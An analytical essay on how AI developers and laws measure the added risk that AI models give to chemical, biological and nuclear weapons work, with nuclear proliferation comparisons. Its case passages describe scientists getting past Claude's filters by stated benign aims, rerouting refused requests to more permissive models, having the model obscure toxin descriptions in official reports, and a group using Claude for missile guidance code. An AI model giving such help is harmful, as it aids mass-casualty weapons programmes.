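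Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. The one on biological weapons, by Gopal and colleagues in 2023, identified a threat but did not describe the existing risk or give evidence of marginal risk. It reported that open language models could produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. Others replied that the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues consider the incomplete studies insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but do not call them wrong.

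Analysts using the framework choose the baseline. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises an earlier policy brief from the same group, which proposed comparing open models with either closed models or pre-existing technologies. Kapoor and colleagues also allow hypothetical baselines, such as a restricted release of the same model. They warn against assuming that the restricted version would be safe, since users can get around a company's safeguards too.

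They also acknowledge that the framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and the downsides of withholding the model, and that it covers only threats somebody has already thought of. Analysts face a further problem when they use the framework repeatedly and take the current state of the world as the baseline each time.

### The moving baseline

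Suppose that 100 people in the world could build a particular weapon, and that each new AI model raises the number by 20%. The first model raises it to 120 and the second to 144. Each developer compares its model with the best one already available and accurately reports an increase of 20%. After ten releases, about 619 people (100 × 1.2¹⁰) could build the weapon, which is 6.2 times the original number, although no single increase looked large.

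Percentages also hide how many more people each release adds than the one before. The first release adds 20 people and the tenth adds 103, more than the original 100, yet both developers report an increase of 20%. A rule that required stronger safeguards for any model that added 25% or more would never apply. If the rule instead compared every model with the original 100 and required safeguards once that number had doubled, it would apply at the fourth release, when the number reaches 207.

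The remedy is therefore to fix the baseline at a past date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this when it defines "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model needs strong safeguards before release. A model reaches that level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Elsewhere, the framework describes the baseline as existing tools without access to frontier AI. The year 2021 fits that description fairly well, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

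In August 2026, the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting this framework. The company was still using the existing levels on 30 October, when it classified GPT-Rosalind-6 as High in biology and chemistry.

A baseline set at a fixed date can include the AI available at that time. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are less capable than the leading ones, suggests early 2024 as an example. A developer would treat its model as safe from catastrophic risk if it was less capable than the leading models of that time, scored well below them and human experts on tests of dangerous skills, and had no special training on chemical or biological data. This baseline counts gradual increases in risk after early 2024 but leaves out any risk that AI had already added by then.

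A fixed baseline measures the effect of AI as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of one release decision. In the example, the tenth model exceeds the original baseline by 519 people. If its developer held it back, the ninth model would still be available, so the number would fall by only 103. An eleventh model no better than the tenth would also exceed the baseline by 519, but holding it back would change nothing.

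A past baseline also becomes harder to reproduce every year. Researchers can take chatbots away from the control group, but they cannot easily remove the papers, videos and protocols that people have put online since 2021, or find volunteers who have learned nothing from a chatbot. Laboratory equipment changes too. Anthropic notes that cheaper DNA synthesis and standardised kits have lowered some of the material barriers to biological weapons. If the control group uses the kits of 2021 while the AI group uses today's, the measured effect of AI will include the improvement in the kits. If both groups use today's kits, the trial isolates the effect of AI but no longer has a 2021 baseline.

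OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union, mixes fixed and moving baselines in its three tiers of CBRN risk. A model belongs in tier 1 if it offers minimal advantage over publicly available information or search engines, with no date specified, and in tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. As public information improves, partly because of AI, a model could meet both descriptions by adding little to what anyone can now find online but a great deal to what they could have found in 2021.

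It makes sense to report both figures. The total uplift since a fixed date shows whether the accumulated danger is great enough to require safeguards, and the uplift over the best current alternative shows how much of that danger one developer controls.

### "Others will release it anyway"

A competitor's equivalent model changes the baseline only once it is released, so withholding a model can still prevent the attacks it would have added before then. Suppose a model would add one successful attack a month for three years, until better defences made it useless to attackers. Releasing it would add 36 attacks. If a perfect substitute appeared four months later, withholding the model would prevent 4 of the 36. Developers sometimes argue that withholding a model is pointless because a competitor will soon release an equivalent, but in this example it would prevent 4 attacks with weapons of mass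 destruction.

More generally, let *r* be the added attacks per month, *H* the number of months for which the model would matter, *L* the delay before a substitute arrives, and *s* the share of the original model's added risk that the substitute reproduces. Withholding then prevents

*r* × [*L* + (1 − *s*)(*H* − *L*)]

attacks. With a perfect substitute, *s* is 1 and only the delay counts. If the substitute reproduces three quarters of the added risk, withholding prevents 4 + 0.25 × 32 = 12 attacks, three times as many. The certainty of the prediction matters too. If there is a 20% chance that nobody releases a substitute at all during the three years, and otherwise a perfect one arrives after four months, the expected number prevented is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 36, or 10.4.

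A delay is less valuable if a patient attacker waits for the substitute, because withholding the model then only postpones the attack. It also postpones whatever good the model would have done. But four months could be enough to close a gap in the screening of DNA orders, and the attack might then fail. A release can also speed up competitors, who study the model, train their own on its answers or feel pressure to match it. In that case, the delay *L* would have been longer if the developer had held the model back.

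The best-known measure of the delay is the gap between closed models and the open ones that follow them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated this gap with an index that combines scores on many general benchmarks. The estimate shows roughly when anybody will be able to download a model of similar general ability, but it leaves out several things that matter for weapons. A developer may remove dangerous biology from its training data, so an open model could catch up in mathematics and programming and still be behind in virology. The largest open models need expensive hardware, which a lone attacker may not have. The estimate is also based on past releases, and companies could stop releasing their best models openly.

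Safeguards further complicate the comparison. If a closed model reliably refuses dangerous requests, an attacker may get more help from an open model that is four months behind. The closed model then adds nothing for that attacker. But once an open model offers the same help without safeguards, the closed model's developer may be tempted to use the argument about substitutes to justify dropping its own.

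OpenAI has a written policy for roughly this case. If another company releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. Even with that last condition, the policy lets the least careful developer in the industry determine how far the others may lower their safeguards.

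A developer may find it difficult to confirm what a rival has done. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, says the company increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Its example is from September 2026, when OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at what it calls "a real competitive cost". A developer that doesn't know its rivals' standards doesn't know the baseline it needs to argue that others would release the same thing.

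The argument also fails when everybody uses it. Suppose two companies are about to release equally dangerous models on the same day. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds nothing, because the other model will be available anyway, yet the two releases together add all of the risk. If each company takes the other's release as fixed, neither has a reason to withhold its model, although an agreement between them would prevent the harm. The competitor's model therefore belongs in the baseline for a company that cannot influence its competitor, but not for a regulator that can restrain both.

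### How developers and laws word the comparison

Developers' safety policies set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Each threshold implies an actor, a baseline and an amount of help, though the policies often don't state all three. California and the EU have adopted similar language. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act.

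The table covers version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in that version are CB-1 and CB-2.

| Document | Actor | Baseline | Amount of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance that enables them to create known threats |
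| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model working without human intervention | None named | Enables a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production process |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | None named; its 2025 trials used the internet | Significant help with known types of weapon |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Teams with expert support | None named | Significant help with novel weapons of far greater destructive potential |
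| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | None named | Uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Low- to high-skilled actors, depending on the weapon | Existing tools and resources | The model "uniquely" enables a catastrophic scenario |
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools | "Material uplift", enough to produce and deploy a weapon reliably |
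| SB 53 | Anyone | Public sources other than foundation models | Expert-level assistance that materially contributes to mass casualties or very costly damage |
| EU code | Malicious actors | None named | Significantly lower barriers to entry, or significantly greater impact |

The policies use "novice" for different kinds of people. OpenAI's novice has a basic technical background, so a recent biology graduate qualifies. Amazon's wording also covers someone with no scientific training, and a model could enable the graduate long before it enabled that person. Several of the policies have a separate level for experts, where the concern is usually a worse weapon, not just more people being able to build one.

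None of the developers in the table puts a number on the help, so the complaint about "material uplift" applies to all of them. Amazon comes closest to describing the enabled group, since it specifies a non-expert who can reliably produce and deploy the weapon. Google DeepMind refers to added expected harm, which is closer to marginal risk and so more relevant to the danger, but also harder to test. OpenAI's *Preparing for future ai capabilities in biology* concedes that even its capability assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon.

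Meta and OpenAI both ask whether an outcome is "net new", meaning that a given actor could not achieve it with existing tools, and OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria. But OpenAI counts only the tools available at a past date, giving 2021 as an example, and excludes frontier AI. Meta counts whatever exists now, so its baseline can move as new tools are released. Meta's requirement that a model "uniquely" enable a scenario, read literally, would never be met when two companies released equally dangerous models. Amazon's phrase "publicly available research or tools" could have a similar effect if the tools include rival models.

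The EU code's description of CBRN risk avoids these problems mainly by leaving the baseline open. It refers to barriers becoming "significantly lower" but gives no date for the comparison.

SB 53 has a more precise definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, including by giving expert-level assistance with a CBRN weapon. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Rival AI models are therefore not part of the baseline, and a developer cannot invoke the exclusion merely because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. The exclusion also covers only information. A model that diagnoses why a user's experiment failed gives help that probably no public page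 contains in similar form.

Even this baseline can shift, because the law sets no cutoff date for public sources. If someone uses a model to write a clear guide and posts it on an ordinary website, the guide arguably becomes a public source, and later models that repeat it could fall under the exclusion.

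## Actors who could already build a weapon

The case for concentrating on enabled actors depends on already capable actors doing the same harm with or without the tool. Of the 10,000 people in the example who would try to build a weapon, 10 succeed either way. Suppose each success kills 100 people. The 30 enabled actors then kill 3,000, and the 2 misled actors would have killed 200 without the tool, so the tool adds 2,800 deaths. But if the tool also lets each of the 10 already capable actors kill 1,000 people instead of 100, it adds another 9,000 deaths. A trial that recorded only who succeeded would not detect this increase.

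The assumption can fail in four ways:

- A worse weapon: an actor who would have killed 100 people kills 10,000.
- Faster or cheaper work: a project that would have taken ten people three years takes three people one year.
- A higher chance of success on each attempt: an actor's chance rises from 50% to 80%.
- More attempts: an actor who would have attacked once attacks three times.

These effects multiply, because the expected deaths from an actor over some period equal the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the deaths per success. A tool that raised all three by half would multiply expected deaths by 1.5³, or about 3.4. Speed and cost matter indirectly, because an actor who finishes sooner or spends less can try again, and a small team that works for a year is harder to detect than a large one that works for three.

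A higher chance of success weakens the original argument least, because a trial that recruited equally skilled people would measure the change. The other effects can leave the success rate unchanged.

A case from conventional weapons shows a tool replacing labour for people who already had relevant skills. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group ran several copies of the model at once and gave each a role. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon, and nobody knows how far they would have got if they had hired engineers instead.

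### Wider access and a higher ceiling

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes tools that widen access to existing capabilities from tools that raise the ceiling of harm. He expected language models mainly to widen access and biological design tools mainly to raise the ceiling. The combination worried him most:

| | Without language models | With language models |
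|---|---|---|
| Without design tools | A few actors can cause large-scale harm | More actors can do what those few could |
| With design tools | The few can cause greater harm | More actors can cause that greater harm |

Wider access creates enabled actors. A higher ceiling makes already capable actors more dangerous, and the original argument leaves this out.

Sandbrink expected a higher ceiling because of a hypothesis that evolution forces natural pathogens to trade off how easily they spread against how severely they harm their hosts. A designer might escape that trade-off. He considered terrorism with such a pathogen improbable, because very few people would want to do it and the design would still take considerable skill, time and resources. He also called the risks in his article largely speculative.

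His discussion of states shows how a tool could lead to more attempts without making anyone much more capable. The United States developed biological weapons in the 1960s but never included them in its war plans, because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed friendly troops. Iraq never used its own, probably because it was unsure they would work and feared retaliation. If AI made biological weapons more predictable, or easier to aim at a particular area, some of those reasons for restraint would disappear, though the fear of retaliation would remain unless the weapon was also harder to trace.

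As Sandbrink anticipated, the division between language models and design tools no longer matches the division between access and ceiling very well. Language models can now run design tools for their users, and a design tool would itself widen access if its designs worked without laboratory testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining the two may make misuse faster and more accessible, sophisticated and scalable, and that testers may miss some capabilities if they evaluate each kind of software separately. It is therefore better to assess any tool for both effects.

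### Does expert uplift come first?

Some biosecurity writers argue that evaluators should watch experts more closely than novices. When a model gets better at biology, experts can use the improvement first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. By the time a novice completes a difficult laboratory procedure with AI help, people with more training may have been benefiting for years. A safety threshold based on novices would then be reached too late.

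Some writers note that past perpetrators often had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo's lead biologist had a doctorate in virology, according to Sandbrink, and al-Qaeda's lead scientist was a microbiologist. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

However, trained people can't always build a weapon. Aum's biologist had a doctorate but failed to produce a working biological weapon. Sandbrink thinks an AI assistant might have helped him past some of his mistakes, although the cult had other problems too. That would make him a potential enabled actor despite his training. Only the anthrax case clearly involves someone who could succeed without AI, and the question there is whether a tool would have made the attack worse. These cases are a good reason to include trained people in uplift trials, but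 they are weaker evidence on whether a tool adds no risk from actors who are already capable.

Chan and colleagues expect the gains from AI to vary with training. People with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field may use AI to work in an unfamiliar one. Specialists already have basic competence, so they mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. On this account, the first people AI enables to build a weapon may well be those with partial training who are stuck on one or two specific problems.

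Expert uplift is a useful early warning only if novice uplift tends to follow it. That is plausible for reading, planning and design, where a better model can take over more of the work. It is less clear for laboratory work, because a model could save a virologist months of reading and still leave a beginner unable to keep cells alive. Expert uplift is also harder to measure because experts vary widely in skill, and the group may include both a recent graduate and a professor with twenty years' experience. One solution is a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with AI and a different task without it, in random order. This compares experts with themselves, but it depends on the two tasks being equally hard.

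A risk model from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, focuses on lone actors for the opposite reason. They start with the lowest capability, so a tool has more room to change the outcome. If a state programme already has a 90% chance of success, no tool can add more than 10 percentage points, while a lone actor with a chance near zero could in principle gain almost 100. But this room only sets a maximum. In the example of 10,000 people, the tool made no difference to the 9,958 who fail either way, though they had plenty of room to improve. The 100% limit also applies only to the chance of success, so a tool may still make the weapon of a reliable state programme much more lethal.

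Another reason to study novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million wants to commit mass murder. There would then be 300 would-be attackers among 300 million people without advanced training in biology, and 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. A tool that raises each novice's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points adds 0.3 expected successes, while one that raises each expert's chance by 30 points adds 0.06. The experts' added successes would have to be five times as deadly to add as much expected harm, which is possible. The calculation also assumes that motive is equally common in both groups, which nobody has established, and it leaves out state programmes, where a government supplies the motive and recruits the scientists.

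So a tool could help experts first but eventually add more deaths by helping novices. An evaluator who can run only one trial has to choose between testing experts, which could give an earlier signal, and testing novices, which more directly measures what may be the larger risk.

### Success as a level of harm

Defining success as killing at least a stated number of people repairs the original argument. An actor who could kill 100 people without the tool and 100,000 with it counts as already capable at a threshold of 100 deaths, but as enabled by the tool at a threshold of 100,000. The table applies this definition to three invented actors.

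| | Deaths without the tool | Deaths with it | At 100 deaths | At 10,000 deaths | At 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor A | 0 | 100 | enabled | fails either way | fails either way |
| Actor B | 100 | 100,000 | already capable | enabled | enabled |
| Actor C | 20,000 | 90,000 | already capable | already capable | fails either way |

Actor B, who would not have counted at the lowest level under the original argument, now does. But any single level still leaves someone out. Actor C kills 70,000 more people with the tool but is not enabled at any of the three levels in the table.

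The solution is to use every level. Let *e*(*t*) be the number of actors enabled at the level of *t* deaths, and *m*(*t*) the number misled at that level. Then

added deaths = the sum of *e*(*t*) − *m*(*t*) over *t* = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Actor C is enabled at the 70,000 levels from 20,001 to 90,000, one for each extra death. Actor B is enabled at 99,900 levels and actor A at 100, so the total is 170,000, exactly what the tool adds. The formula also covers attempts that fall short of their aim but still kill people, since these count at the lower levels.

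This preserves the claim that all the added danger comes from enabled actors, provided that each actor makes one attempt and timing doesn't matter. If a tool lets someone carry out three attacks that kill 1,000 people each, instead of one, that person could have carried out any one of the attacks unaided and so wouldn't count as enabled. An analyst could instead count total deaths over ten years, which would make the person enabled at the level of 3,000 deaths. Faster work would then count whenever it brought an attack inside the ten years. But an attack in the second year would still count the same as one in the eighth, although the six extra years might have been enough to develop a vaccine or improve the screening of DNA orders.

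The more complete definition is further from anything researchers can measure, because nobody can run a trial that follows would-be attackers for ten years and counts their victims. It also no longer singles out novices. A state programme that needs the tool to kill a million people is enabled at that level, just as a student who needs it to kill ten is enabled at a lower one. Concentrating on enabled actors then means concentrating on anyone whose harm the tool increases, which is sound advice, but an evaluator can't use it to decide whom to recruit.

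### What Anthropic found about expert teams

Setting separate thresholds for known and novel weapons, as Anthropic does with CB-1 and CB-2, is a rough version of this repair, with two levels of harm. In June 2026 Anthropic applied both thresholds to a model it released in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to selected partners.

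Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though the company called the CB-2 judgment "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. It found the model too weak at generating open-ended ideas and recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class specialists. But it also concluded that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success.

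The evidence comes from small exercises. Anthropic considered one of them the strongest sign of CB-2 capability. In it, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. This is a beneficial task that requires skills similar to those used in weapons work. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, which Anthropic took to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

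Six teams are weak evidence for that conclusion. If generalists and specialists were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five. The result is therefore little evidence that the generalists were better, and it cannot show that the two groups were equal. Every team used the model, so the exercise did not measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. Independent graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. If they were right, the model saved a great deal of planning time, but the exercise included no laboratory work.

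A second exercise did have a comparison group, with seven chemists using the model and three using only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, mostly rated as moderate. The resulting plans looked plausible but left practical obstacles that the model could not resolve. The model made arithmetic errors, started with over-optimistic plans and presented invented figures in the same confident tone as real ones. It was more useful to people with more expertise, which supports the claim that experts benefit first. The generalists' success in the crop exercise is evidence against that claim, at least for experts working outside their speciality.

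Anthropic's CB-2 threshold still reflects the original argument, because it depends on whether a model can replace the rare specialist whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. The relevant teams are those that would fail without that specialist but succeed with the model. If a team already has the specialist and the model halves the time it needs, that doesn't count towards the threshold. A model can therefore make capable teams considerably more dangerous and remain below CB-2, which is roughly how Anthropic describes Mythos 5.

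Anthropic restricted advanced biology on Fable 5 without waiting for the model to cross the threshold, and began a programme to give vetted users access to the same capabilities in Mythos 5. It judged the remaining risk from novel weapons to be low but higher than for any previous model. It also thought a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected capabilities, for instance by stealing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. The company believes frontier models could accelerate these programmes.

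Anthropic reached the same conclusions about the next version, Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty about CB-2. According to an outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the newest known automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. Anthropic was therefore judging its latest model partly with tests it had introduced for earlier ones.

### Requests from working scientists

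On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of scientists who had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic's account of what it blocked and what the scientists were doing is more complicated than CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), which reported that the company had blocked the scientists.

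In the first case, Anthropic's automated filter stopped requests for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The requests came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and began sending sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models. For these researchers, the baseline without Claude included those models, so a refusal from Claude denied them only the help it could have given beyond what those models provided.

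In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two of its weakest models, and the company estimates that the help was mostly clerical.

The other three users met little resistance until Anthropic banned the accounts. A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The draft took about an hour and named a laboratory associated with a state. The filter let the work through because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. The other two, both researchers in state-supported programmes, used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. One told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in official progress reports.

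Anthropic says its filter let the toxin work through by design, because the filter was meant to keep novices from making known weapons. The company had designed its safeguards to stop the people it thought a model was most likely to enable, and that group did not include trained researchers working on novel compounds.

These cases do not show that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders cannot check its account. It also did not compare the researchers' progress with what they would have made without Claude. An hour is fast for drafting a grant application, but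 a faster application may have little effect on when the research finishes.

Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks current chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on biological risk, according to the Greek news site Enikos's summary of a New York Times analysis. He welcomed Anthropic's monitoring, provided its account was accurate.

Anthropic concluded that filters cannot reliably detect intent in this kind of technical work, and that vetting users is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Vetting should stop many customers of anonymous resellers, but it may do less against a state that hides its purpose from its own scientists. Anthropic points out that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

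## Nuclear test cases: centrifuges, laser enrichment and 3D printing

The history of nuclear weapons provides decades of evidence on how much a new technology helps states build them. States often have a high chance of building a weapon without a new tool, so the tool may make no difference to whether they succeed. Analysts have still worried in turn about gas centrifuges, laser enrichment and 3D printing.

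The disputes over centrifuges, laser enrichment and 3D printing are mainly about uranium enrichment. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and enrichment raises that share. Weapons need much higher enrichment than power reactors do, but the same technology can produce both levels. The other route to a bomb uses plutonium, which a state extracts from spent reactor fuel.

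### Centrifuges and the states that built their own

Governments have long tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by restricting exports of sensitive equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in 1993 that such controls fail when a country can make the equipment itself. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former US State Department adviser, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s design, without foreign help or controlled imports.

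He drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret US and British government studies. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He concluded that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The necessary tools had been state of the art in the 1950s, but ordinary industry later surpassed them.

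Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's claim that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), says in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states had no outside help. Either figure may overstate how often such efforts succeed, because small projects that failed early are less likely to have left a record.

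The plants can also be small. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build one able to supply a bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

If Kemp is right, many states can already make the material for a bomb, but few choose to build one. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges independently and never built nuclear weapons. An export control can prevent a weapon only if the state could not make the material without the import, and on Kemp's account few such states remain. Kemp therefore wants governments to focus on the reasons states seek nuclear weapons, such as security threats and status.

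He does not want to abolish export controls. Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because their institutions could not run a research programme well, and he thinks technical barriers can make this weakness worse. Controls also restrict access to more advanced centrifuges and to other routes to a bomb. Jenkins adds that a state without imports must spend time finding and fixing its own mistakes. A delay of a few years can matter a lot if a government changes its mind or loses power in the meantime.

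### What foreign help added

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig compared states that received nuclear help with states that did not, and reached a more favourable view of supply controls. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) studied "sensitive nuclear assistance", which he defined as help designing or building a weapon, a significant supply of weapons-grade material, or help with a plant that could produce such material. The definition excluded ordinary research reactors, power reactors and scientific exchanges.

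He found 12 recipients between 1945 and 2000. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan), or 25%, acquired nuclear weapons in that period, compared with about 4% of the other countries in his data. But the two groups differed in many ways besides the help, so he used a statistical model to estimate the risk that a state without nuclear weapons would acquire them in a given year. The data covered 156 countries and 5,901 country-years (one country in one year). He adjusted for national income, industrial capacity, military rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers, type of government and openness to trade.

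Assistance raised the estimated risk by 711%, to about eight times the level without it. Among the 18 states that had weapons programmes, the estimate rose by 338%, to about 4.4 times the level without assistance. Both estimates are imprecise, as the published standard errors imply 95% intervals from about 2.3 to 28 times for all states and from 1.1 to 17 times for those with programmes.

How much risk assistance adds depends on the state's starting risk. If a state had a 0.1% chance of acquiring the bomb each year, assistance that multiplied that chance by eight would raise its chance over twenty years from 2% to about 15%. A state's existing industrial capacity had a much larger estimated effect than assistance, multiplying the risk by about 31.

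The main problem is that suppliers do not choose recipients at random. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, found that a supplier's strategic situation best explains whether it provides help. For example, suppliers favour states with which they share an enemy, and a state with a dangerous enemy has its own reasons to want a bomb. In Kroenig's data, recipients faced a long-standing rival in 76% of their country-years, compared with 27% for other states. Recipients were also much more industrialised.

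To deal with this, Kroenig matched each observation of a recipient with one of a similar state that had received no help. The two groups were then closely balanced on the measured characteristics, and the estimated increase in risk grew to more than 1,200%. However, matching cannot balance unmeasured characteristics, such as how determined a government was to get the bomb. The smaller estimate among states with weapons programmes suggests that motive may explain part of the main result.

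Kroenig's yes-or-no measure also treats very different kinds of help as equal. France built Israel a reactor and a plutonium plant, gave it a weapon design and trained its scientists. Egypt also counts as a recipient because of French help in 1980, although in his own case history Kroenig attributes the failure of its nuclear program to a lack of substantial foreign assistance.

Kemp and Kroenig disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Kemp asks whether a state can build centrifuges and Kroenig asks whether it ends up with a weapon. All 12 recipients on Kroenig's list had help with plutonium, but only six had help with uranium enrichment. Two of the three that succeeded, China and Israel, received their help around 1960, before the period when Kemp thinks the barrier disappeared. Foreign assistance could have made a large difference to those programmes and still add little to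 a centrifuge programme that starts today.

Assistance can even set a programme back. Montgomery argues this in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, using the network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge plans from a European company and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and the company had already abandoned the design. Khan also lacked the designers' tacit knowledge. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to follow his plans, and the resulting centrifuge took six years to complete. Kemp estimates that countries developing their own simple machine took two years on average.

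Pakistan still got the bomb, so the stolen plans did not make it a misled actor in the strict sense, but they may have delayed it by several years. Comparing it with countries that built their own machines has its own selection problem, since those countries may simply have had better engineers. Montgomery observes that the states that ask for help are often those least able to use it. If so, comparing recipients with more capable states would understate what assistance achieves. Kroenig's estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

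### The dispute over lasers

Researchers have tried for decades to enrich uranium with lasers, but in 2006 lasers still looked like another method that would never be profitable. An American enrichment company had abandoned its laser project in 1999, and few people took much notice when General Electric acquired the rights to an Australian process called SILEX in 2006, according to Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*.

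GE Hitachi, the company developing SILEX, then applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to build a plant in North Carolina. In 2010 the physicist Francis Slakey and the economist Linda Cohen called on the commission to assess first whether the technology would help other countries get nuclear weapons. The developers had said that a SILEX plant would take up 75% less space than a centrifuge plant and use much less energy. Slakey and Cohen argued that this would make such a plant extremely difficult to detect. They estimated that the technology would benefit the average American household by no more than 45 cents a month.

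They also answered the objection that somebody else would develop the technology anyway. They argued that dangerous states had acquired an enrichment method only after somebody else had proven it on an industrial scale, so any delay would be useful. Khan, for example, took his plans from an established European centrifuge programme.

*From Rags to Enriches*, a Hudson Institute commentary by a former State Department official, replied that most of the damage was done once the world heard that efficient laser enrichment was possible. Other countries no longer had to worry that the research was a dead end, and refusing the licence would not change that. The commentary also pointed out that Iran had secretly experimented with lasers long before the SILEX announcement. Inefficiency had never stopped a determined state either. South Africa built its bombs with an enrichment method that used dozens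 of times as much electricity as centrifuges.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Slakey and Cohen mostly worried that a spy could steal designs from a working industry. The Hudson commentary was about what one licence would add when the news was already public. A licence could add little to other countries' interest in lasers even if the plant gave them much more to steal.

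The commission granted the licence in 2012, but low uranium prices stalled the project. Snyder (2016), in *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology*, added the technical analysis that the public debate had lacked, modelling a plant able to make enough material for at least one weapon a year. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, his preliminary finding was that such a plant might need less space, energy and skill than a comparable centrifuge plant. Snyder did not have access to the real design, and the panel said the results showed the need for a formal public assessment.

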